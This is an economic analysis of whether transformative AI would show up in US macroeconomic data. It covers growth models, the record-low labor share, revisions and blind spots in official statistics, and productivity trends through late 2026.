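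In a task-based model of the economy, output requires many different tasks, all of them necessary. When a machine takes over a task, the income from it goes to capital instead of workers, which raises the capital share. As the machine improves, the task becomes cheaper and spending shifts toward work that still needs people, which lowers the capital share. These two effects can offset each other for decades. Trammell and Korinek show that if firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining manual tasks each year, output grows at a steady rate, because concentrating workers in fewer tasks has the same effect as making each worker more productive. AI could therefore automate much of the work people do without breaking the Kaldor facts.

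Jones and Tonetti calculate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changed:

new output / old output = [1/(1 − s)]^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here s is the share of GDP that those tasks account for, and σ is now the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which they set at 0.3. Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise output by less than 1 percent. If cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP, making all of it infinitely productive would raise output by a little under a fifth. With a higher elasticity the gain would be much larger. Output would rise by half at 0.5 and more than triple at 0.75.

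They also simulate an economy in which automation spreads and speeds up research. If machines keep improving at the pace seen in private business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent above its old trend. The capital share eventually goes to 100 percent if machines take over every task and to zero if people must always do a few of them. In an intermediate case, it stays near 37 percent while growth accelerates. Growth looks the same in all three cases for about 75 years, so growth data would not show which case the economy was in.

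The weakest part of this exercise is its measure of past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT to list essential tasks and judge how far machines had taken over each one at different dates. They infer from the answers that machines in private business have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. If the true rate of automation were half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum would drop to 0.1 points.

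The reply to the weak-link argument is that a bottleneck lasts only until machines can do the last essential tasks. Jones and Tonetti's own model supports this. In it, if machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry, growth would pass 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040. Income would become infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always required people.

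The dispute is therefore largely about timing. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) argues that the large gains come late because the vast majority of weak links must be eliminated first. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) forecasts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, arguing that automation will come sooner than Jones assumes.

A few tasks still done by people might not hold growth back. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) models AI that learns each task from data produced by ordinary economic activity. In the model, if the capital stock is fixed, the share of tasks done by people shrinks more and more slowly, so some human work persists for a long time. If the capital stock can grow, output still explodes in finite time, while wages stagnate in the long run.

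New kinds of work could also support the labor share, as they have in the past. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the share settles at about 40 percent if no new tasks appear and about 60 percent if new tasks fully offset automation. Trammell and Korinek doubt that new tasks can keep doing this indefinitely, because people have a limited set of physical and mental abilities, and machines that matched all of them could do the new tasks too.

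### Would the labor share fall to zero?

Trammell and Patel argue that once labor is no longer a bottleneck, the capital share will rise to 100 percent. Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that the share could rise a long way but considers 100 percent a special case. To reach it, either machines must be perfect substitutes for people, or capital must grow without limit relative to labor. The second condition requires the return on capital to stay high enough forever to cover depreciation and keep people saving.

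Rapid progress makes it harder for capital to keep accumulating, because it makes existing machines obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30 percent of its value each year and savers want a 3 percent return, capital must earn at least 33 percent a year. If returns fell below this level, accumulation would stop, perhaps with capital's share of income at 70 or 80 percent. But progress also makes new machines more useful, and Albrecht leaves open which effect is stronger.

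In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), Trammell considers a different objection, that people may want some things, such as live music, because a human provides them. Machines could make every other good so abundant that one more unit would be worth almost nothing, while the supply of human performers would stay limited. Even a mild preference for human work could then push the labor share toward 100 percent. Trammell still expects the labor share to approach zero, because land and other goods are scarce too, machines will create new products to spend money on, and enjoying a human performance takes time away from better alternatives. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1 percent of US GDP today.

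Imas thinks concerts are the wrong example. A patient might pay extra for a doctor to deliver a diagnosis in person even if machines did the rest of the doctor's job. Nobody has good data on how much people across the economy would pay for such human contact, so neither forecast has much evidence behind it. The final figure matters little for early warning, because a labor share of 30 percent would be as clear a break from the past as a share of zero. A more serious problem is that the labor share could hold steady or rise during the early stages.

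### Direction and order

None of these models predicts the full sequence, so we have to infer the order from which changes depend on others. Interest rates can respond to expectations alone, since people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. Firms have to build data centers and robots before they can use them, so investment rises before output. After that, the order depends on what AI automates first. If AI automates research first, TFP should accelerate well before the labor share falls. If it starts with production, output and the labor share should move at about the same time.

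*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also gives reason to expect the labor share to move late. As long as AI is a tool that needs human users, people keep the income that does not go to physical capital. Once AI can do all essential tasks, the scarce input is the hardware it runs on, and the share of income going to computing equipment and robots rises toward 100 percent.

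Theory is least clear about the capital-output ratio, which equals the capital share divided by the return on capital. If the capital share nearly tripled and the return stayed at 11 percent, the ratio would rise from 3 to almost 9. If the return rose proportionally more than the capital share, the ratio would fall. In the example where each machine builds one more machine a year, it falls to 1. Jones and Tonetti hold investment at 20 percent of output and depreciation at 5 percent, which gives a ratio of 2.5 at 3 percent growth but only 0.8 at 20 percent growth. A construction boom could raise the ratio at first, before the new capital had much effect on output.

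| Aggregate | Predicted direction | Likely order | Where theory is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real interest rate | Up | First, if people expect faster growth | The timing depends on beliefs, which may be wrong |
| Investment ratio | Probably up | Early, before output | Higher returns may raise or lower saving |
| TFP growth | Up | Early if AI automates research first, otherwise with output | Capital accumulation alone can drive rapid growth |
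| Labor productivity growth | Up | As firms put AI to use | Weak links could keep the acceleration small for decades |
| Growth in income per person | Up | With labor productivity | Same as for labor productivity |
| Labor share | Down | With output if AI automates production first, otherwise late | Could hold steady or rise while essential tasks need people |
| Capital-output ratio | Unclear | Possibly up during construction, then down | The capital share and the return on capital both rise |

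## How late and incomplete are the official statistics?

Growth models describe what AI would do to the economy, but observers see the economy only through official statistics. US agencies publish their first figures within weeks and revise them for years. Even the revised figures would leave out some effects of AI. A few accounting changes could also look like a transformation when none was under way.

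### From January to the first figures

Suppose that growth doubles from 2 to 4 percent a year on January 1. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the US national accounts, publishes its first estimate of GDP about 30 days after a quarter ends, so the first figure to reflect the change would come at the end of April. It would show growth of about 3 percent, only half of the acceleration, because quarterly growth compares average output in one quarter with average output in the quarter before. Those averages correspond roughly to output in mid-November and mid-February, and half of the time between those dates falls before the change. The full 4 percent would first appear at the end of July.

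The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) publishes productivity figures about a week after GDP is released, combining BEA's output figures with data on hours worked. The first estimate comes out within 40 days of the end of the quarter, a revision about 30 days later and another about 60 days after that.

Estimates for the first quarter of 2026 followed this sequence, beginning with BEA's *GDP (Advance Estimate), 1st Quarter 2026* (2026). Growth rates in the table are annualized, so they show how much a series would grow in a year at that quarter's pace.

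| Date in 2026 | Release | Figure for January to March |
|---|---|---|
| 30 April | GDP, first estimate | 2.0 percent growth |
| 7 May | Productivity, first estimate | 0.8 percent growth, labor share 54.1 percent |
| 28 May | GDP, second estimate | 1.6 percent growth |
| 4 June | Productivity, first revision | 0.3 percent growth, labor share 53.7 percent |
| 25 June | GDP, third estimate | 2.1 percent growth |
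| 30 September | Annual revision of GDP | 2.5 percent growth |

The June cut to estimated productivity growth came from lower output, since the estimate of hours did not change (Quartz, 2026). Three weeks later, BEA raised its estimate of GDP growth again. The annual revision, in BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026), put growth higher than any of the three earlier estimates.

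TFP figures take much longer to appear. BLS released its first figures for 2024 on 21 March 2025. That December, *Revised total factor productivity 2024* raised TFP growth in private business by 0.2 percentage points to 1.5 percent. On the same schedule, the first TFP figure covering January 2026 would appear in about March 2027. Industry figures come out even later. BLS's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 came out on 20 November 2026. The more detailed industry accounts that BEA produces with BLS did not cover 2024 until April 2026 (BEA 2026).

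Tax returns, which matter for measuring profits, are the slowest source. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the newest corporate returns available for the September 2026 update were for 2023. At that pace, returns for 2026 would enter the accounts in September 2029.

### How much the figures change

Between 2000 and 2024, the estimate of quarterly GDP growth changed by an average of 0.52 percentage points from the first release to the third (BEA, 2026). These revisions have more than halved in size since the 2010 to 2014 period. Later revisions are larger. *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components* (Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf, 2024) compares early estimates for 1999 to 2022 with the latest available figures. On average, the first estimate differed from the latest by 1.21 points,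 and the third, published two months after the first, was barely closer, at 1.19.

Revisions to the first estimate of growth average zero, with a standard deviation of 1.56 percentage points. If they are normally distributed and independent of growth, a quarter in which output grew at 2 percent has about a 10 percent chance of being first reported as 4 percent or more. Errors of this size matter a great deal at the start of an acceleration, though they would hardly matter if growth were 20 percent.

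The third quarter of 2026 is a recent example. On 29 October, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of Congress reported GDP growth of 3.4 percent. On 5 November, BLS put productivity growth at 3.6 percent, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). By 25 November, BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) had revised its estimate of GDP growth up to 4.3 percent, so the output figures behind the productivity estimate were out of date.

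From 2000 to 2019, the first and third estimates of quarterly productivity growth differed by an average of 0.76 percentage points, and they differed in sign in 7 of 79 quarters. Revisions to growth over four quarters are much smaller, with a standard deviation of about 0.3 points compared with 1.0 for quarterly growth, mainly because annualizing a single quarter's growth multiplies any error by about four. But a four-quarter figure takes a year or more to fully reflect a change, and telling a new trend from noise takes longer.

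Investment figures are less reliable. Fixler and colleagues find that revisions changed the annualized growth rate of private investment by an average of 4.7 percentage points, and that of business structures, the category that includes data centers, by 8.3 points. First estimates for structures were also 3 points too low on average, so an observer relying on them would tend to notice a building boom late.

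Factor shares depend on the income side of the national accounts. Gross domestic income (GDI), the sum of wages, profits and other income from production, equals GDP in principle but differs in practice because the two are estimated from different data. Revisions after the third estimate stay within 2 percentage points about 77 percent of the time for nominal GDP growth, compared with about 60 percent for nominal GDI growth. The 2024 annual update changed quarterly real GDP growth by an average of 0.3 percentage points (BEA 2024), but it raised real GDI growth for 2023 from 0.4 to 1.7 percent (Stars and Stripes 2024).

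Revisions to the BLS labor share are usually a few tenths of a point. (This series is lower than the one behind the 61 to 66 percent range because BLS calculates it differently.) In May 2026, Indeed Hiring Lab (2026), the research arm of a job-search site, reported the first-quarter share as 54.1 percent, the lowest since 1947. Four weeks later, BLS revised it to 53.7 percent. Most of that revision came from the previous quarter, for which BLS had cut annualized growth in unit labor costs, or pay per unit of output, from 4.6 to 2.1 percent. Over one quarter, that cut lowers unit labor costs by about 0.6 percent, and so lowers the labor share by about 0.3 points.

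Revisions can also erase a record low. BLS (2026) first put the second-quarter figure at 52.9 percent, and *Second Quarter 2026, Revised* lowered it to 52.8. But the next release described the third quarter's 53.0 percent as the lowest in the series, so the second-quarter figure must have been revised back up, probably with the annual revision of GDP.

### What the final accounts leave out

Better data correct many early errors, but they cannot add things the accounts are not designed to count, such as the use of free services. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, report that in May 2025 OpenAI had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid service and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Household consumption in the accounts does not explicitly include the service that free users received. Statisticians could value it at the cost of providing it, at the price of the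 paid version, or through experiments in which people choose between the service and money.

This omission is small relative to GDP. The free use would have come to about $92 billion a year worldwide at $20 a month, the price of a standard ChatGPT subscription. Even if all those users had lived in the United States, that would be only about 0.3 percent of the country's $33 trillion GDP. Leaving it out could therefore hide a few tenths of a percentage point of growth, but it could not hide a transformation of the economy.

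Business use raises a different problem, because GDP can rise without the accounts showing that AI caused the increase. GDP counts only final products, so when a law firm pays for an AI service, statisticians subtract the payment as an intermediate input, like electricity, to avoid counting it twice. If AI helps the firm draft more contracts, GDP still rises, provided that statisticians measure the contracts properly. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with the Industrial Revolution, when national accounts would have recorded more steam engines and more cotton without revealing the factory system.

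Surveys fill only part of this gap. One British survey found that 20 percent of firms were using or testing AI in 2023, and another found 19 percent in 2024. Neither asked how much firms spent on AI, and one takes place only every three years.

Cloud computing also blurs the line between intermediate inputs and investment. A bank that buys $10 million of servers and AI software has made an investment. If it rents the same capacity from a cloud company, the rent counts as an intermediate input, and the equipment and the profit on it count toward the cloud company's industry. *Is Software Eating the World?* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) argues that part of such spending is the customer's use of capital. Under the current treatment, a rise in capital income can look confined to the software industry even after AI has spread well beyond it.

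Software that firms write for themselves has no sale price, so statisticians value it mainly by adding up its costs, especially programmers' pay. If a bank spends $10 million a year on such software, and AI then lets it write twice as much for $2 million, its investment valued at cost falls by 80 percent. The price index would have to fall by 90 percent to show that the volume doubled, but an index based on programmers' wages would not fall. Faster automation of programming could therefore lower measured investment. The accounts also treat much of what firms spend on reorganizing work around AI as a current cost instead of an investment.

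The 2025 System of National Accounts, the international standard for these statistics, makes AI a separate type of software and recommends recording data as an asset. Countries that follow it should be able to measure firms' investment in AI better. The standard does not settle how much those investments are worth, and the working group behind it recommends that data, too, be valued by adding up costs. Coyle and Poquiz expect conventional statistics to show a transformation only after long lags, because classifications, surveys and even concepts have to be updated first.

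### Putting a price on AI

Statisticians calculate real output by dividing spending by a price index, so any error in the index causes an error in measured growth. Suppose spending on AI services rises by 40 percent in a year while the price per unit of use falls by 30 percent. The number of units used has then doubled. If each unit is also 50 percent more capable, the price of a given amount of capability has fallen by 53 percent, and real output has tripled. Statistics based on an index that missed the quality improvement would leave out half of the increase.

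BEA's 2026 update includes a new price index for consumer software that adds prices for games and for hosting and online software. But according to Bontadini and colleagues, no existing official index captures the fall in the price of AI. They construct a trial index of the quality-adjusted cost of AI output. It includes gains from any part of the system, such as the chips, the software and the model.

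Bontadini and colleagues treat a fall in AI's price relative to other products as a leading indicator of AI's spread. In their framework, this relative price falls when other prices rise, AI becomes more capable, or sellers cut the quoted price. In the long run, it falls at about the same rate as the gap in TFP growth between the industries that produce AI and those that use it. A fall can therefore reveal progress among AI producers before their customers have reorganized to benefit from it.

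Taken alone, their index suggests that AI will spread widely in the coming years. Their estimates of how firms switch between inputs are less dramatic and fit the weak-link argument. As with computers, a falling price would show that progress was continuing, but not how much it was raising economy-wide output.

### Chain-weighting

Even with perfect prices, statisticians still have to combine thousands of products whose volumes grow at different rates. The US accounts weight each product by its share of spending and keep updating the weights, a method called chain-weighting:

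growth in real GDP ≈ sum of (share of spending × growth in volume) for all products

A service that makes up 2 percent of spending adds 2 percentage points to growth when its volume doubles. If falling prices have already cut its share to 1 percent, the same doubling adds only 1 point.

Now suppose the price falls by 75 percent each time the volume doubles, so each doubling halves spending on the service. With all other products unchanged, the first doubling raises output by 2 percent at the old prices and by 0.5 percent at the new ones. The official formula averages these to get about 1.25 percent. The second doubling adds about 0.6 percent and the third about 0.3. The total never passes about 2.5 percent, however many doublings follow. Measured at the original prices, ten doublings would make the economy 21 times as large.

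The low figure is partly justified, because prices reflect what one more unit is worth to buyers, and more of a nearly free service may be worth very little to them. But it also means GDP is a poor measure of technological change. In the 2021 essay *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, John Wentworth argues that real GDP growth mostly tracks products that technology has not revolutionized. A smooth GDP curve is therefore weak evidence that technology is advancing smoothly.

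Trammell has also pointed out that full automation would make measured growth ambiguous for the same reason. If machines raised the output of every product by 30 percent a year, GDP would grow by 30 percent under any weights. But if land or live human performances stayed scarce and took up most of people's spending, measured growth could be low while the output of everything else grew very fast. New products add to the problem because they have no earlier price for comparison, so the accounts can miss much of what buyers gain when a product first appears.

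Growth of 3 percent would therefore not rule out full automation. The opposite error is much less likely, because chain-weighted growth can reach 20 percent only if products with large shares of spending grow very fast.

### False signals

Changes in the accounts' definitions could also create a false break. Counting data as an asset, for example, turns some current spending into investment. In an economy with output of 100 and labor income of 60, adding 3 of data investment raises output to 103 and lowers the labor share from 60 to 58.3 percent, though nobody earns less. BEA introduces new definitions in comprehensive updates about every five years and revises earlier years as well, so the false break would mainly mislead someone who compared new figures with those published before the change.

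Companies can also book profits in other countries. If a US AI company transfers its software rights to a foreign subsidiary, income from those rights can count toward the other country's GDP. US output and the US capital share are then understated, and the other country's are overstated. In 2016 Ireland's Central Statistics Office reported that Irish GDP had grown by about 26 percent in 2015, largely because multinational companies had moved intellectual property and other assets there. An observer who defined explosive growth as anything above 20 percent a year would have wrongly concluded that it had begun. World GDP is a better guide because these transfers largely cancel out, but it takes longer to compile than the US figures.

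## What does the fall in labor's share show?

In the third quarter of 2026, US workers' pay came to 53.0 percent of the output of businesses outside farming, the lowest share in a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) series that starts in 1947. A broader measure also reached a low. According to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), wages and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income that quarter, and 2026 may become the first year since records began in 1929 in which employees receive less than half.

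The labor share is at a record low, but its decline began around 2001, and economists had several explanations for it before generative AI existed. The record low is therefore not clear evidence of transformative AI, even though growth models predict that such AI would eventually push the share down.

### What the two measures count

The two figures differ by more than three points because they include different people's pay and divide it by different totals. The broader measure divides the pay of all employees by all income from domestic production. The BLS measure covers only business outside farming, which produces about 76 percent of GDP. It leaves out government, nonprofit institutions and owner-occupied housing, and adds estimated pay for the self-employed, according to the technical notes to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

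These choices partly offset each other. Leaving out government lowers the BLS share, because pay makes up most of government's measured output. Adding pay for the self-employed raises the share, and so does leaving out owner-occupied housing. National accounts treat homeowners as landlords who rent to themselves, and almost none of this imputed rent is labor income.

On the BLS measure, labor's share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 percent since 2010 (Phillips, 2026, *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*). It is now about one percentage point below that range.

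The labor share index in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) fell from 94.4 in the second quarter to 93.7 in the third. The share appeared to rise from 52.8 to 53.0 percent because the bureau revised the second-quarter figure upward after publishing the 52.8. If an index of 93.7 corresponds to 53.0 percent, the revised second-quarter share is about 53.4 percent, and the share fell by about 0.4 points.

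### Accounting choices that move the number

A shopkeeper who owns the shop earns one income from both work and capital, so statisticians have to decide how much of it is pay. BLS assumes that the self-employed earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector. Suppose output is 100, employees earn 50, and the self-employed work a tenth as many hours and earn 8. BLS would count 5 of that 8 as pay, which gives a labor share of 55 percent. Counting all of it would give 58 percent, and counting none 50 percent. *The Decline of the U.S. Labor Share* (Elsby, Hobijn and Şahin, 2013) found that the method of estimating self-employed pay accounted for about a third of the fall in the headline measure up to that time.

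Housing matters mainly for measures of the whole economy. If rents rise faster than other prices, the labor share falls even if no machine has replaced a worker. *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share* (Rognlie, 2015) found that housing accounted for the entire increase in capital's share of net income in large rich countries since 1948.

The treatment of software and research has a larger effect on the US figures. Statisticians once counted this spending as a current cost, but they reclassified software as investment in 1999 and research and artistic works in 2013. As with data, the change adds the same amount to output and to capital income and leaves pay unchanged. *Labor Share Decline and Intellectual Property Products Capital* (Koh, Santaeulàlia-Llopis and Zheng, 2020) found that this change explains the whole decline in the US labor share, which has no long-run trend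 under the old treatment.

The decline is still real despite that result, since firms do own the software and earn money from it. But the measured decline depends on counting all of this income as capital income, a convention that Koh and co-authors dispute. Returning to the old treatment would make it harder to detect AI's effects, because much of the income that AI creates would come from software.

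The last choice is whether to subtract depreciation from output. Suppose output is 100, pay is 56, and depreciation, the value of capital that wears out, is 16. The gross labor share is 56 percent, and the net share is 56 out of 84, or 66.7 percent. If depreciation rises to 18 while output and pay stay the same, the gross share is still 56 percent but the net share rises to 68.3 percent.

AI could cause a shift like this, because chips lose value much faster than buildings. To keep the net share at 66.7 percent when depreciation rises to 18, pay would have to fall by about 1.3, lowering the gross share by 1.3 points. So the gross share can fall because businesses have to replace more equipment, even if workers and owners divide what is left in the same proportions.

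Depreciation can't fully explain the current low, however. National income excludes depreciation, and wages' share of it also hit a record low, 54.7 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according to an analysis by the advocacy group Groundwork Collaborative reported in Common Dreams. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in a November 2026 speech that changes in how statisticians assign income explain part of the fall, but that a downward trend remains after adjustment, according to a summary in EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026).

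### Rival explanations

Some explanations attribute the fall to technology. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, distinguish the labor demand lost when machines take over tasks from the demand gained when new tasks create work for people. They estimate that from 1947 to 1987, automation reduced labor demand by about 0.48 percent a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47 percent. From 1987 to 2017, the loss rose to 0.70 percent a year and the gain fell to 0.35 percent. They infer both effects from changes in industries' labor shares, after allowing for changes in wages and the cost of capital, so anything else that moves those shares could be mistaken for automation or new tasks.

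Karabarbounis and Neiman (2014), in *The Global Decline of the Labor Share*, instead emphasize the price of capital goods. They found that labor's share of corporate output fell by about five points worldwide between 1975 and 2012, while capital goods became about 25 percent cheaper relative to consumer goods. They estimate that firms' switch to cheaper capital explains about half of the fall. This explanation holds only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1. Their estimate is about 1.25, but most others are well below 1.

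Most of the US decline in labor's share did not occur within the typical firm, where cheaper machines should also have lowered it. *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms* (Autor, Dorn and co-authors, 2020) used US census data on individual firms and found that sales had shifted toward large, highly productive companies that pay workers an unusually small share of their revenue. The share within the average firm changed much less. The fall was also larger in industries where sales had become more concentrated.

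If large firms face little competition, they can charge more than their products cost to make. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, estimate that the average US markup over marginal cost rose from 21 percent in 1980 to 61 percent in 2016. That rise seems too large to fit the fall in labor's share. In the simplest model, labor's share is inversely proportional to the ratio of price to marginal cost, so it would have fallen by a quarter. Scheid (2026) gives a BLS average of 62.4 percent for the 1980s, which would have fallen to about 47 percent, but the share was actually about 56.5 percent in 2017. Part of the measured markup probably pays for overheads such as research and marketing.

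Trade is another possible explanation, since companies can move labor-intensive production abroad and keep the rest at home. Elsby and co-authors found that labor's share fell most in the US industries most exposed to imports. By extrapolation, growing exposure to imports could account for 3.3 percentage points of the 3.9-point fall in the payroll share over about 25 years. But Karabarbounis and Neiman found that labor's share also fell in China, India and Mexico, where it should have risen if trade had merely moved labor-intensive work from rich countries to poorer ones.

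Workers may also have lost the power to claim part of their employers' profits. Stansbury and Summers (2020), in *The Declining Worker Power Hypothesis*, note that union membership in the US private sector fell from about a third of workers at its peak in the 1950s to 6 percent. In their view, weaker unions and more pressure from shareholders explain why companies' profits rose without much sign of higher investment. The timing fits this account poorly, because unions had been shrinking for decades before 2001.

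Comparing countries could help separate these explanations, but the result depends on how much housing and self-employment each country's national accounts include in the corporate sector. Gutiérrez and Piton adjusted for these differences in *Revisiting the Global Decline of the (Non-Housing) Labor Share* (2020) and found that labor shares had been fairly stable in the major economies other than the United States. If they are right, the main cause is particular to the United States, such as its market structure or labor law, since European firms could buy the same cheap computers. But a later review by Karabarbounis, *Perspectives on the Labor Share* (2024), still found declines in other countries as well as in the United States.

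The explanations also overlap. A company that automates well can grow until it dominates its industry, and a credible threat to automate or move abroad weakens its workers' bargaining position. No single cause is generally accepted. For early warning, the most useful fact in the 2024 review is that the US labor share was already at its lowest level since the Great Depression by 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only in November of that year.

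### Is the recent fall fast enough?

Labor's share has been falling for 25 years, so new lows are expected even without AI and are weak evidence of its effects. An AI-driven fall should be faster than the old trend. The BLS measure of the share was 63.9 percent in the first quarter of 2000, according to Popular Information's *A new low for American workers*, and has since fallen by about 0.4 percentage points a year on average. Over the year to the third quarter of 2026, it fell by about 0.9 points.

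That is twice the average pace, but the earlier decline was uneven too. By about 2010 the share had fallen to around 57 percent or less, a loss of about 0.7 points a year for a decade without generative AI. Comparing the latest fall with the models doesn't settle the matter either. In the earlier example with an elasticity of 1.25, the labor share falls by a little over 0.4 points a year. If machines were perfect substitutes for workers, it would fall by an average of about 2.3 points a year. The latest fall is between these two rates, and it covers only one year.

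The past year's decline, which Barr described as particularly steep, looks less so in the revised data. In September, Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures for the business sector implied that the labor share fell about 3 percent over the year to the second quarter. After the November revisions, the BLS's *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) put the fall at 1.8 percent. The two sectors differ only in whether they include farming, so the revisions probably removed close to half of the decline.

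The September figures also show why labor's share fell. The labor share is hourly pay times hours, divided by price times output. Its growth rate is therefore roughly growth in hourly pay, minus growth in productivity, minus growth in the price of output. The table applies this formula to the business sector, in percent a year.

| Period | Hourly pay | Productivity | Price of output | Implied change in labor share |
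|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 5.4 | 3.0 | 2.0 | +0.4 |
| 2025 | 4.5 | 2.2 | 2.4 | −0.1 |
| Year to second quarter of 2026 | 3.5 | 2.1 | 4.7 | −3.3 |

If AI were taking over workers' tasks on a large scale, productivity should have accelerated while pay lagged. Instead, productivity grew more slowly than in 2024, when the labor share edged up. The big changes were faster inflation and slower pay growth. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes the inflation of spring and summer 2026 to oil. Wages often take time to catch up with a burst of inflation, so part of the fall in labor's share could reverse.

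The same release can be used to make a rough estimate of the change since ChatGPT appeared. The business labor share rose slightly between early 2023 and early 2025, then fell, and by mid-2026 it was about 1.5 points below its early 2023 level. That drop is well within the range of past declines, and almost all of it came in the year of high inflation.

### Is it concentrated where AI is used?

AI is better at some kinds of work than others, so a fall in labor's share caused by AI should start in industries such as software, finance and professional services and be weak in restaurants or construction. A fall caused by workers' general loss of bargaining power should appear in almost every industry.

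Suppose the most exposed industries produce a fifth of business output. If they caused all of the past year's 0.9-point fall in labor's share, their own labor share would have had to drop by about 4.5 points that year. A drop that large would be easy to see in industry data, but on the current schedule, the detailed industry accounts for 2026 will not appear until about April 2028.

Until then, employment data are the best substitute, and they don't suggest an effect of this size. In Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026), Barr said that AI had caused "relatively little displacement" so far and cited evidence that it had created some jobs. He also saw signs that it is replacing workers, especially younger and less experienced ones, in some sectors. These workers earn less than average, so losing some of their jobs would reduce total pay relatively little. AI could also hold down wages without eliminating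 jobs, and employment data would not show this.

### Who receives the income?

When labor's share of income falls, another share must rise. If AI caused the fall, much of the gain should go to the owners of information capital. If market power or workers' weak bargaining position caused it, profits should rise across many kinds of business, including those that make little use of AI.

So far the gain looks mostly like general profits. Phillips quotes the JPMorgan economist Michael Feroli, who finds that the return on capital in nonfinancial companies is high by historical standards and that it shifted to a higher level around the pandemic, before generative AI reached the public. BLS reports that profits per unit of output at these companies rose by 17.8 percent over the year to the second quarter of 2026, the fastest rise since late 2021. That earlier surge, which AI can't explain, also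 came during a burst of inflation.

Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the record low in labor's share largely predate AI. He credits a decade of ordinary automation, restrained hiring after the pandemic and capital spending. Scheid, writing for S&P Global, attributes the low partly to growing use of AI. The profit data fit Daco's account better, though Daco himself thinks AI has already concentrated gains in fewer firms.

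However, information capital is becoming large enough to affect the labor share. Roytburg reports that net imports of large computers, the customs category that includes AI servers, reached an annual rate of $450 billion in August 2026, compared with about $50 billion a year through 2023. If servers lose 30 percent of their value each year and investors want a 3 percent return, a year of purchases at the August rate would have to earn almost $150 billion a year, or about 0.6 percent of nonfarm business output. The labor share would fall by about 0.3 percentage points if the servers earned this by adding to output while total pay stayed the same, and by about 0.6 points if they earned it by replacing workers.

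These are estimates of what the servers would need to earn, and buyers may wait years for such returns or never get them. Most of the income would also go toward replacing the equipment, so it would lower the gross labor share more than the net one. Allowing for the value that older servers lose as new ones arrive, three years of purchases at the same rate would lower the labor share by about 0.7 to 1.3 points in total, or 0.2 to 0.4 points a year. The labor share fell by about 0.7 points a year in the 2000s, so AI hardware alone could match that pace only if purchases grew. Jones and Tonetti found that the share of business income going to information technology had fallen since about 2000. If the servers did earn these returns, that share should start to rise again.

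## Would productivity growth reveal the change in time?

Growth models differ on when AI would lower the labor share, but in all of them transformative AI would eventually raise output per hour. In the latest US data, for the third quarter of 2026, nonfarm business labor productivity grew at an annual rate of 3.6 percent, as output rose 3.7 percent and hours rose 0.1 percent, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year, which is close to the postwar average.

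A single quarter of productivity growth is weak evidence of a change in trend because quarterly growth is erratic. If trend growth rose from 1.5 to 3 percent a year, it would take four to seven years for the change to show clearly in simple averages. A jump to 10 percent would stand out within a year, but by then explosive growth might already be close.

### How much of the growth comes from AI?

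Productivity growth in the second quarter of 2026 looked weak at first. Newsroom America reported an annual rate of 1.4 percent in August, but BLS raised the figure to 2.1 percent in November. Growth has clearly improved over a longer period, averaging 2.2 percent a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019.

Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, thinks AI is behind the improvement. In February 2026 he estimated that productivity had grown by about 2.7 percent in 2025 and said that the economy was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase", according to Fortune (2026). He added that it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this. But according to BLS figures, growth slowed from 3.0 percent in 2024 to 2.2 percent in 2025.

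In the third quarter of 2025, output in the information and communication industries rose while employment fell. Stephen Brown of the consulting firm Capital Economics concluded from this that AI was making a large contribution to productivity, as Fortune reported. But these industries sell AI as well as use it, so their output per worker would rise in an AI boom even if their customers gained nothing from AI.

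The main argument against a large role for AI in the recent productivity gains is timing. According to Money and Banking's *Productivity and Employment*, an August 2026 commentary, growth in output per hour picked up after 2023, while AI-related investment surged only after 2024. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, Federal Reserve Board, 2026) finds that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far and that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. This evidence fits Gregory Daco's view that the gains largely predate AI.

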